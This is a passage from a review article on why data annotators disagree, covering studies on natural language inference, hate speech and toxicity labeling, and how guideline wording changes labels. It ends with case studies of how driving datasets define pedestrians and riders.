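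Annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, on 188 of the 500 items. Without the rejected labels, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise was inevitable, because dropping unpopular labels increases agreement. Items still had 1.5 different labels on average after the errors were removed. That figure is probably high for the task as a whole, because all 500 items came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

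Counting votes was a poor way to find the errors, because annotators will often defend a label that few others choose. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious by several methods and checked how many of the top 100 were errors. A random ranking would find about 15. Ranking labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them found 35, and ranking them by how few of the other three annotators had accepted the reasons given for them found 47. GPT-4, the stronger of the two language models tested, found 46.

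Like repeat labelling, the second round detects slips and changes of mind, but not a misreading that an annotator holds consistently. An annotator's own interpretation of a vague instruction therefore counts as legitimate variation.

### One shared truth or several

Chew and colleagues analysed these labels with mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an error from measured features of an item, such as sentence length. It also estimates how much the odds vary between items and between annotators for unmeasured reasons.

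Their first analysis assumed that each item had one true label, the one whose reasons had won the most approval. The odds of error varied more between items than between annotators. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 1.35 times the odds. Sentence length, shared words and other visible text features explained almost none of this variation.

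Ambiguity was a much stronger predictor of error. The odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 11.2). The estimates imply that a typical annotator makes an error on roughly 6% of unambiguous items and 35% of ambiguous ones.

This result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues derived ambiguity from the annotations themselves. They coded an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. Suppose three annotators choose neutral and one chooses entailment. If anyone accepts the reason for entailment, including the person who wrote it, the item becomes ambiguous. An unambiguous item can contain a dissenting label only if everyone, including the annotator who chose that label, rejected the reason for it. Dissent is therefore concentrated in ambiguous items almost by definition. Chew and colleagues describe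 the measure as a diagnostic and do not claim that ambiguity causes the errors.

The evidence for the third term, the occasion, is also weak, because no annotator labelled an item from scratch twice. The regression instead treats two ways of scoring the same label as two trials. Both score the label as right or wrong, but one also takes into account the annotator's later verdict on the reason, so differences between the two scores reveal little about fatigue or distraction.

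The second analysis judged each annotator by their own standard, counting a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected the reason for it. In a reversal of the first result, items now hardly differed, while an annotator one standard deviation above average had more than three times the usual odds of error. The odds of error on ambiguous items were 0.68 times those on other items. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators see their decisions on ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagree. This may well be true, but the coding also lowers the odds of error on ambiguous items, because an item becomes ambiguous when an annotator stands by a dissenting label.

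The third analysis examined whether people accepted each other's reasons. It divided the variation in those judgements among the item, the person who wrote the reason, the person who judged it, and the particular pairing of writer and judge.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
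| Writer | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues proposed that item variance should dominate if a task has one shared truth, because some items confuse everybody. If annotators have their own truths instead, the variance between writers and between pairings should be much larger than the item variance. They conclude that the three analyses together favour stable individual readings over one shared truth.

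This conclusion is stated more confidently than the figures support. Writers and pairings both vary less than items do, so the evidence comes mainly from differences between judges, and a judge who accepts nearly every reason may be lenient rather than reading the sentences differently. The 16 pairings also include four in which people judged themselves, so part of the pairing effect could come from annotators favouring their own reasons. All the estimates about people come from only four annotators. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may side with each other because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and they present the method as evidence for individual readings, not proof.

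Other data on the same task suggest that people differ from one another more than they waver. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of their responses. So most had a clear opinion when they answered, though this doesn't show whether they would have the same opinion two weeks later.

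### Asking the same person twice

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grid that combines how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier labels.

| | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their own labels** | Straightforward item | Subjective item with several valid views |
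| **They change their own labels** | Systematic error, or a change in values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation |

Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, natural language inference, and deciding whether a word refers back to something. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. On inference items, self-agreement was 72.6%, so clear opinions evidently do not always last. The items came from the most disputed parts of their datasets, and people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones.

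Abercrombie and colleagues report that their experiment, which was small, failed to validate the grid. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, to see whether each type landed in the predicted cell. Their agreement on the sorting was low, with scores from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and the types they settled on were not significantly related to either kind of annotator agreement. The theory also predicted that annotators would be more consistent with themselves on social questions, but the results did not clearly show this. Self-agreement on offensive language was 74.4%, about the same as on inference.

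A gap in the guideline would be hard to place in the grid anyway. The Hale message would look subjective if each annotator had settled on a reading of "an individual", and ambiguous if they made a new guess each time.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeat labels to correct the accuracy scores of classifiers. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could label the item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let p_flip be the chance that a given label departs from it. With two possible labels, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

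$$r=2p_{\text{flip}}(1-p_{\text{flip}}),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_{\text{flip}}=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

If a share p of the labels are "toxic", the estimated share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$p^*=\frac{p-p_{\text{flip}}}{1-2p_{\text{flip}}}$$

Their main example is the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, which includes about 100,000 repeat labels. Few comments had enough repeat labels to estimate p_flip individually, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments with similar levels of disagreement. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p_flip 17.6%. For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, correcting for this inconsistency raises the toxic share from 60% to about 65%, so about a third of annotators would still call the comment harmless.

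Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against these primary labels instead of the majority's choice. For toxicity they used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's choice would score 1 on an ordinary test, but it reached only 0.734 against the primary labels, so better training could hardly have helped.

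They calculated the same ceiling for five tasks, with and without the correction for inconsistency.

| Task and measure | Ceiling on raw labels | Ceiling after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
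| Meanings of a word (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Removing annotators' inconsistency with themselves barely raises the performance ceiling for toxicity and adult content. Most of the loss on those tasks seems to come from annotators who disagree with each other and would give the same answers again. Inconsistency matters more for news credibility, but that dataset has no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues had to estimate p_flip from similarities between annotators.

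The correction is also incomplete. Gordon and colleagues could work out primary labels more directly for 577 comments that the same annotator had labelled at least three times. On these comments, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary and primary labels, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. The true ceiling for toxicity may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.734.

Gordon and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement is irreducible, because people dispute what counts as harassment. Their data fit this view but can't establish it, because an annotator who has filled a gap in the guideline in their own way will also repeat their label. A new sentence in the guideline might change that label. Gordon and colleagues recommend calculating the ceiling on a small pilot dataset and revising the task until the disagreement that is left cannot reasonably be resolved,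 which would test part of their claim.

Sometimes even one person labels the same item differently at different times. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, sorted webcam images of Mount Fuji by whether the view was perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the three labelled a reference set in May 2025 and relabelled 232 of its images that August, giving 54% of them a different label.

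Many of these changes were small. Of the 161 images that received one of the four classes both times, 94% stayed in the same class or moved to a neighbouring one, and 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good views (perfect or clear) and poor ones. The annotator presumably marked the other 71 images as unusable in August. If so, these images account for more than half of the changes, and the annotator was less sure which images were usable than how to classify them.

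The same project also shows a stable difference alongside this wavering. When student annotators saw images that the reference annotator had labelled cloudy, they chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. Every student who labelled more than thirty reference images had trouble with this boundary. The written rule defined cloudy as "substantial cloud overlap" and obscured as a mountain "mostly or entirely hidden", and the students evidently needed less cloud before they called the mountain hidden. Reidsma and Carletta's test on disagreed items would detect such a one-sided pattern, whereas a majority vote would usually label these images "obscured". When Bible and colleagues merged the four classes into good and poor, agreement with the reference rose from 49% to 90%, but the labels no longer distinguished a perfect view from a merely clear one.

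### Reading the items to find the cause

Repeat labels can show that a disagreement is stable, but not what it is about. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) instead read the items, looking for features that could lead people to different answers. They read 450 items with 100 labels each and 60 more on which the original five annotators had produced no majority. They found ten sources of disagreement and grouped them into three classes, one of which is underspecified guidelines. An item could have several sources, and they made 508 source assignments across the 450 items.

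| Class | An example | Share of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Does Sir James's nod mean that he agrees? | 68% |
| Underspecified guidelines | Do both sentences refer to the same prime minister? | 20% |
| Annotator behaviour | Annotators overlook a small detail that the hypothesis adds | 12% |

The guideline class covers three gaps. The most common gap is about whether two sentences refer to the same thing. In one item, the premise says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis says that her husband did. This is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same term of office, but the two men could have served at different times. The guideline has no rule for this, and the 100 annotators split 24 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction. The second gap is about when a hypothesis has to be true. The third is about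 questions, which are neither true nor false. Annotators had to label the premise "Where is art?" with the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", and 59 chose neutral while 40 chose contradiction.

A gap in the guidelines does not always produce disagreement. In 17 of the 102 cases that Jiang and de Marneffe attributed to the guidelines, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label. In one case, the hypothesis was true after a product's release but uncertain before it, and the guidelines did not specify which time to consider. Ninety annotators still chose entailment. A developer who inspected only disputed items would have missed this gap.

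The 20% figure depends on how the coders separated disagreements caused by the guidelines from those caused by the sentences. In one item, Sir James nods after someone calls a situation absurd, and annotators must decide whether he thinks so too. Jiang and de Marneffe classified this item under uncertain meaning, and 63 annotators chose entailment while 35 chose neutral. But a guideline could state how likely an inference must be to count as entailment, and whether small added details matter. If a definition is underspecified whenever it omits a rule someone could have written, 20% is probably too low.

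Annotators may also have had reasons other than those the coders identified. Jiang and de Marneffe's two coders, both trained linguists, agreed fairly well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69). *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) applied the same scheme to reasons that ordinary annotators had written down while labelling, and the result matched the linguists' coding at only 0.30. On about 13% of the data, annotators had given the same label for different reasons. The annotators of *ToxiREX* avoided this mismatch by sorting their own disagreements, but people may not notice a gap in a guideline if they have already filled it themselves.

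### A blurred item or a silent guideline

Suppose a team fits Chew and colleagues' model to its harassment labels and finds two messages with a large item term. One repeats an insult without showing whether the sender endorses it. The other calls Minister Hale too dim to run a bus stop. Annotators disagree about the first because the message lacks information, and about the second because the guideline has no rule that settles it. The labels can still look identical, since annotators may split evenly on both messages and change their minds about both a month later.

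Where item variance dominates, Chew and colleagues recommend both making the items clearer and improving the instructions, because the variance alone doesn't show which of the two is at fault. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) wrote in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that the field had no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous content from disagreement caused by underspecified guidelines or annotators' behaviour.

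Collecting more labels under the same guideline will not show why annotators disagree about each message, but changing the guideline can. The team could add the sentence about public officials and give both messages to new annotators. If they agree about the message on Hale but still disagree about the repeated insult, the guideline caused the first disagreement and the message itself caused the second.

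## Experiments that change the definition and keep the items

An experiment can test directly whether a guideline causes disagreement. Researchers randomly assign annotators to groups and give each group the same messages but a different guideline. Before the annotators read the guidelines, the groups differ only by chance, so if their labels differ by more than chance can explain, the guidelines caused the difference.

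Experiments that change the definition and keep the items can measure whether annotators agree more, whether their labels shift in one direction, or both. Agreement rises when a new wording leads annotators to interpret the category more similarly. Labels shift in one direction when annotators choose "harassment" more often under one wording than under another, and this shift makes errors systematic.

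### A personal opinion or a written standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They argue that a developer should choose one or the other based on what the data are for. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs annotators' own opinions, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy.

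The choice also affects what a disagreement means. Under a written standard, it means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate, and the developer can find out which. When annotators give their own opinions, the developer has no correct label to check them against and so can't tell a sincere opinion from a mistake.

Many datasets fall between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that two followed neither approach clearly and four followed one only moderately. One of the two unclear cases had 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which each annotator had to decide alone. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, links the choice of approach to recruitment, with prescriptive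 guidelines suited to small, selected groups of annotators and descriptive ones to large, diverse crowds.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers took the posts from an older dataset, choosing only those on which the three original annotators had split two to one.

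| Group | Question | Rules supplied | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The control group is the most informative part of the design because its members answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. It defined hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one. Each person had to decide what "abusive" means, and members of the control group agreed with each other no more than members of the group giving their own opinions. These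 two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views, however the question is worded.

The guidelines may not fully explain the high agreement, because only the prescriptive group's prompt asked people to disregard their personal feelings. This request alone seems unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed. The gain would probably also be smaller on ordinary data, where annotators already agree about most posts.

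Röttger and colleagues report how much annotators in each group agreed, but not how many posts each group labelled hateful. Agreement rose so much that many annotators in the prescriptive group must have given labels they would not have chosen themselves. Those labels could have shifted towards "hateful", away from it, or in different directions on different posts, so the experiment does not show a consistent direction.

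### Short definitions of hateful, offensive and toxic

Researchers often treat "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as near-synonyms, although common definitions of them use different criteria. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) compared a chatbot's labels with those of crowd workers, after giving the chatbot and the workers a popular definition of each term. Under these definitions, a hateful comment expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. An offensive comment contains hurtful, derogatory or obscene remarks. A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make readers leave the discussion.

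Under these definitions, the message about Minister Hale is offensive because it is derogatory, but it is not hateful, because it attacks one man rather than a group. Whether it is toxic depends on how easily readers of that forum take offence.

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, found that annotators do not use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably. Features of the definitions and the annotators' individual characteristics explained much of the difference in how they used the terms. A developer who trains a hate speech filter on "toxic" labels is therefore probably training it to detect a different category.

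But the error can go in both directions. If annotators followed the definitions above, replacing "offensive" with "toxic" would lead them to flag unreasonable comments that insult nobody and stop flagging obscene jokes that no reader minds. The number of flagged comments might hardly change, but the errors would still be systematic because the labels for each type of comment would change predictably.

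The boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" also seems to cause much of the disagreement within a single dataset. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of annotator disagreement in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. They think annotators differ on where hate begins. Relabeling the same posts with a reworded boundary could show whether the definition caused this disagreement. A comparison of six published and in-house safety definitions has examined a similar question with language models.

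### Five definitions and little improvement

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, provide the main evidence against relying on new definitions. They had crowd workers relabel messages from existing datasets under five headings: toxic, abusive, offensive, hate speech, and a combined category for any of the four. Each heading had a short definition, but the examples in the instructions were the same for all five. They ran the task five times for each heading, with different messages each time.

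Agreement was generally low and varied between rounds and between sources of messages. The results for "toxic" and the combined category were the steadiest, but Krippendorff's alpha was still below 0.5 for both. Matching the definition to the data did not help either, as agreement on messages from a hate speech dataset was steadier when people labelled them for toxicity than for hate speech.

Disagreements about swearing suggest one reason. The definition of "abusive" explicitly included profanity, yet annotators disagreed even about messages containing raw profanity. The definition of "offensive" also mentioned profanity, and annotators did not always label such messages as offensive, so a gap in the definition can't explain the disagreement. They may have skipped the definition, or read it and then followed their own sense of the word. In either case, another rewording of the same length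 would probably do little.

The design makes it hard to draw a firmer conclusion. The messages changed between rounds, and the workers could change too, so differences in agreement could reflect either change as well as the wording. Each batch had only 50 messages from each source, so alpha could vary considerably by chance. The fixed examples may also have led workers to interpret all five versions similarly.

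The detailed guidelines of Röttger and colleagues produced agreement on posts chosen for being disputed. Korre and colleagues' conclusion that the task is intrinsically subjective is therefore too strong if it means that no wording can produce agreement. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Korre and colleagues did not test a detailed definition, and a brief one also failed in Röttger and colleagues' control group. Together, they suggest that replacing one short definition with another is not enough to produce agreement.

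Korre and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the new ones. Accuracy ranged from 23 percentage points lower to 21 points higher than in tests on the original labels. One classifier trained on hate speech labels matched 75% of the new toxicity labels on messages from the same source but only 64% of the new hate speech labels. These scores show that the labels changed, but not in a consistent direction.

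### Longer instructions and pictures

Detailed guidelines are longer than short definitions, but length alone may not be what helps. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested this on images from keyhole surgery, in which annotators had to outline the medical instruments. The researchers wrote three sets of instructions:

- The minimal version had 168 words on seven slides and covered only common cases.
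- The extended version had 446 words on ten slides. It added counterexamples and unusual cases, such as text that covers part of the image.
- The illustrated version had 961 words on 16 slides, with pictures and some rare cases.

The annotators were 156 employees of four labelling companies and 708 crowd workers, and each saw only one version. Each company and the crowdsourcing platform labelled the same 234 images four times under each version, producing 14,040 annotated images. Rädsch and colleagues compared the annotators' outlines with high-quality reference outlines and counted a severe error when the outline of an instrument did not overlap the reference at all.

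The extended text made no significant difference. Severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% across the five providers. Compared with the extended text, the illustrated version cut severe errors by between 14% and 52%, depending on the provider. The odds of a severe error with the illustrated version were 0.37 times those with the minimal version, and most of the improvement was on difficult images. The illustrated version did not make annotators' outlines more accurate once they had found an instrument.

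The result for the extended text suggests that adding sentences to a guideline may not fix it. The minimal version did not mention text overlays, for example, and the extended version described them in detail, yet performance did not improve. This contradicts the expectations of professional annotators surveyed for the same study, who thought fuller text would help. They blamed poor instructions for more of their problems than lapses in concentration or poor images.

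Pictures may not explain the whole gain, because the illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the extended one. All providers used the three versions in the same order, with at least ten days between them, so changes over time could also have affected the results. The choice of annotators mattered more than the instructions. Under the same conditions, a company employee's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a crowd worker.

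Because this study had reference outlines, it shows that labels became more accurate and not just more alike. The improvement was consistent across providers. But a severe error meant missing an instrument or marking the wrong place, so the study does not show whether vague instructions make people apply a category too broadly or too narrowly. Instruments are also a fairly concrete category, and an example may not settle disagreements about what is hateful.

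### More context or a new rule

Clearer items and better guidelines address different causes of disagreement, and *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested both on the same items. Annotators rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words in one task and the toxicity of 50 comments by Wikipedia editors in the other.

Instead of a single score, each worker marked the range of scores that they would accept. Chen and Zhang used the average width of the ranges to measure ambiguity, since an unsure worker accepts more scores. They measured disagreement by how little the ranges overlap:

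$$M_d(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\text{overlap}_{ij}-w_j\right)$$

Here N is the number of workers who rated item x, overlap_ij is the share of worker i's range that lies inside worker j's, and w_j is the width of worker j's range on a scale from 0 to 1. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the formula subtracts the overlap expected from two ranges placed at random. For example, if one worker accepts 0.2 to 0.5 and another accepts 0.4 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.35. A third of the first range lies inside the second, compared with 0.4 expected by chance, and a quarter of the second lies inside the first, compared with 0.3. Disagreement is therefore about 0.06, which means the workers agree slightly less than expected by chance.

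For the first remedy, Chen and Zhang added context. The toxicity task showed the comment that an editor was replying to, and the word task showed a sentence that used each word. For the second, they had other workers discuss their disagreements and write general rules, as in other crowd workflows that rewrite guidelines. These workers added five rules to the toxicity task and six to the word task. For each condition of each task, a separate group of 25 workers rated ten items each, which gave every item five ratings.

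| Remedy and measure | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ambiguity of the five most ambiguous items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| New rules: disagreement on the five most disputed items | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context: disagreement on all 50 items | +2.1% | +3.5% |

Each remedy improved the items it targeted. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because items with the most extreme scores in one round tend to score less extremely in the next. But that should have happened under either remedy, and the mismatched remedy produced no significant improvement on the same items. Each comparison used five items, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

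The remedies did less well when Chen and Zhang applied them to all 50 items. Context still reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose slightly in both tasks. Neither increase met the study's threshold for significance. New rules had no significant effect across the full set, and they made workers less sure of their ratings on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because workers had more to consider. In a simulation that chose the remedy for each item, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

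The rules partly explain this. One was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which is close to the sentence missing from the harassment guideline. Another was that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic. The two rules conflict when someone calls a minister's plan "a timetable drawn up by toddlers", because the comment is about a policy and is also condescending. Adding rules to settle particular disputes can create new borderline cases, as one would expect from Hart's argument about vehicles in the park.

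Chen and Zhang measured how widely the toxicity ratings spread, not whether they rose or fell. Their study helps separate the causes of disagreement but does not show a consistent shift in either direction.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The clearest evidence of direction comes from Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and rules for forum comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 crowd workers in each of two conditions judged every item.

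In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. In the other condition, workers read the code and judged whether the item broke it. The answers should match because the code depends only on the three features.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The gap remained across a range of thresholds for combining the 20 answers into one verdict, so majority voting did not remove it. The two conditions differed significantly on 38% of the meal photographs and 63% of the more disputed ones, but on only 3.5% of the forum comments.

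Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the labels differed because workers in the factual condition lacked context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. They told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school. On average, this group's labels still differed significantly from those of people who judged whether items broke the rule.

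Part of the gap may arise because errors accumulate across questions. If workers wrongly see each banned feature in 5% of innocent items, and these mistakes are independent, workers who answer three separate questions will wrongly flag about 14% of those items. People who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. This is weaker support than it seems, because they selected features as reasons for their verdict, and someone who saw no violation had little reason to select any.

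Under all four codes, models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on the factual labels predicted more violations than human judges found. A developer would have this problem whether the cause is arithmetic or leniency. For example, a team might replace "Is this harassment?" with a checklist of insults, threats and slurs to make labelling more uniform. If it then counts every message with a ticked box as harassment, it may flag messages that the same annotators would have let through.

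### Target, intent and the person harmed

Definitions of harmful content often differ in whether they mention a target and an intention. If annotators apply the definition correctly, requiring that abuse target a protected group can only reduce the number of messages they label. When the developer wants this narrower category but the guideline omits the target, the extra labels are all false positives. The Hale message would be one of them if the developer wanted only hate speech.

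Annotators can still disagree about the rest of a definition that names the target. The short definition in Röttger and colleagues' control group named protected groups, but kappa was still 0.15. Korre and colleagues' definition of hate speech also named a targeted group, but they found no clear pattern in the messages that still divided annotators. Neither study added a target while keeping the rest of the definition fixed, so the effect of naming the target remains unknown.

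Intent is harder because annotators usually cannot see it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of platform policies and training datasets, found that policies often rely on what a user meant, while annotation often doesn't account for it. Instagram may allow a post that repeats hate speech to challenge it. If the annotation guideline leaves out that exception, annotators may label the post as hateful, and a model may learn to remove posts by people objecting to abuse.

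Adding the word "intentional" to the guideline would correct the definition, but annotators who see only a short message would then have to guess what the sender meant. They could end up disagreeing because the items are ambiguous instead of because the definition is underspecified. The review recommends showing annotators the conversation, facts about the user and the norms of the platform. It also warns that people may interpret this context differently, which fits the slight rise in disagreement that Chen and Zhang saw when they added context.

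A guideline can reduce guessing about intent by naming visible evidence of it. When users share hate speech to challenge it, Instagram asks them to make that purpose clear. Annotators could similarly treat a quoted slur as hateful unless the sender objects to it. This rule would mislabel sincere critics who don't state their objection, but the developer would know to expect those errors. TikTok's definition goes further and covers content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so annotators don't need to establish intent if they can see an attack.

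Annotators' written reasons suggest that definitions can also fail to specify who is harmed. For *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged 1,000 images that AI models had produced from prompts designed to provoke unsafe results. Each person rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, and could add a comment. They consistently rated the harm to others as greater, although the gap varied between demographic groups. Since the same people rated the same images, the difference probably comes from the question.

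A guideline that asks about "harmful" images without stating whose reaction counts can therefore cause systematic error, because annotators who consider how others would react will probably flag more images than those who consider their own reaction.

In the 5,372 comments, annotators also objected to problems that the official categories of bias, sexual content and violence did not cover, such as distorted faces and images that did not match the prompt. One annotator found a picture of red paint frightening because most viewers would take it for blood. A guideline could settle whether an image that only looks violent counts as violent, and whether poor image quality can make a picture harmful.

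The comments are more useful for identifying possible missing rules than for estimating how common each problem is. A third of the annotators wrote none, and the 14% who wrote more than 20 each produced at least a third of the total. Wang and colleagues also report that the guidelines influenced which images people flagged and how they justified it, but they did not compare different versions of the guidelines. They used a language model to find moral themes in the comments. In a test on other texts, the model detected only 20% of those that human annotators had marked as concerning purity, a theme related to disgust.

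## Case studies of image categories, including "pedestrian"

People disagree about "hateful" partly because their moral views differ. "Pedestrian" involves no moral judgment, but developers of driving systems have trouble defining it too. Their software has to find people in camera images and predict where they will go. It usually treats pedestrians and riders as separate classes because they move differently.

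### Where a pedestrian becomes a rider

In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) examine cases on the boundary between pedestrians and riders. Guidelines very often define a pedestrian as someone walking or standing, and a rider as someone riding a bicycle, motorbike or scooter. A person pushing a bicycle is walking, so they are a pedestrian. A cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light is not walking, standing or, strictly speaking, riding, so neither definition covers them. A common solution is to add a rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

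This works if annotators can see the feet. In some street photographs, the bicycle or another object hides one foot, and in others it is unclear whether the person is on a bicycle.

Annotators can therefore disagree about the waiting cyclist for two reasons. Without the foot rule, the definition is underspecified, and annotators may not know which label applies even when they can see the whole scene. Item ambiguity arises when they have the rule but can't see the foot. A few more frames of video might resolve the second disagreement but not the first.

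The foot rule also turns someone on a kick scooter into a pedestrian every few seconds, each time they put a foot down to push off. Annotators could agree perfectly on these labels, but the labels would be useless for predicting the rider's speed.

A guideline could settle the hidden-foot cases with a default, such as "rider" whenever both legs are not visible. That would make the labels uniform, but it would also introduce a systematic error by labeling some people who are pushing bicycles as riders. Schwirten and colleagues doubt that any finite set of rules could cover every case, as Hart did about vehicles in the park. They add that annotators forget rules when a guideline gets long. This fits the study of surgical images, in which a longer text without pictures made no significant difference.

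### Driving datasets with different rules

Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, uses a different rule. Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define a "person" as a human who "would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary", including people pushing a bicycle or standing beside one without straddling it. Riders rely on a device to move. The cyclist at the red light is straddling the bicycle and so is presumably a rider in Cityscapes, but is a pedestrian under the foot rule.

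A hidden foot matters less under the Cityscapes definition, because annotators only need to see that the person is astride the bicycle. Whether an image is ambiguous therefore depends partly on how the category is defined. Surprisingly, the Cityscapes definition also counts wheelchair users and people in convertibles as riders.

More recent rules do not agree either. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) gives an example specification that defines a pedestrian as any live person on foot, including people pushing bicycles, and a rider as anyone on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard. It describes being on foot as walking, running or standing, so someone sitting on a bench seems to have no class. *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset, lists "pushing" as an attribute of cyclists, so a person who gets off and pushes apparently remains a cyclist. According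 to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, the LLVIP dataset has no cyclist class and counts cyclists as pedestrians.

| Rule | Pushing a bicycle | Waiting astride it with one foot down |
|---|---|---|
| One foot on the ground | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Cityscapes | Person | Rider |
| DARS example | Pedestrian | Rider |
| DrivIng | Cyclist ("pushing") | Cyclist (probably "standing") |
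| LLVIP | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

None of these rules is a mistake, and each may suit its developer's purpose. But a model trained on one dataset and tested on another can be marked wrong for following the rule it learned, and merging the datasets produces contradictory labels for the same kind of person.

Datasets also differ in what they count as one object. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares Cityscapes with two other driving datasets, Waymo and nuImages. Cityscapes labels a cyclist and their bicycle separately, while Waymo and nuImages put both in a single box but give the box different names. *R-LiViT* (2025) uses both conventions in one dataset, labeling the person and the bicycle separately in camera images but as a single "cyclist" in laser scans.

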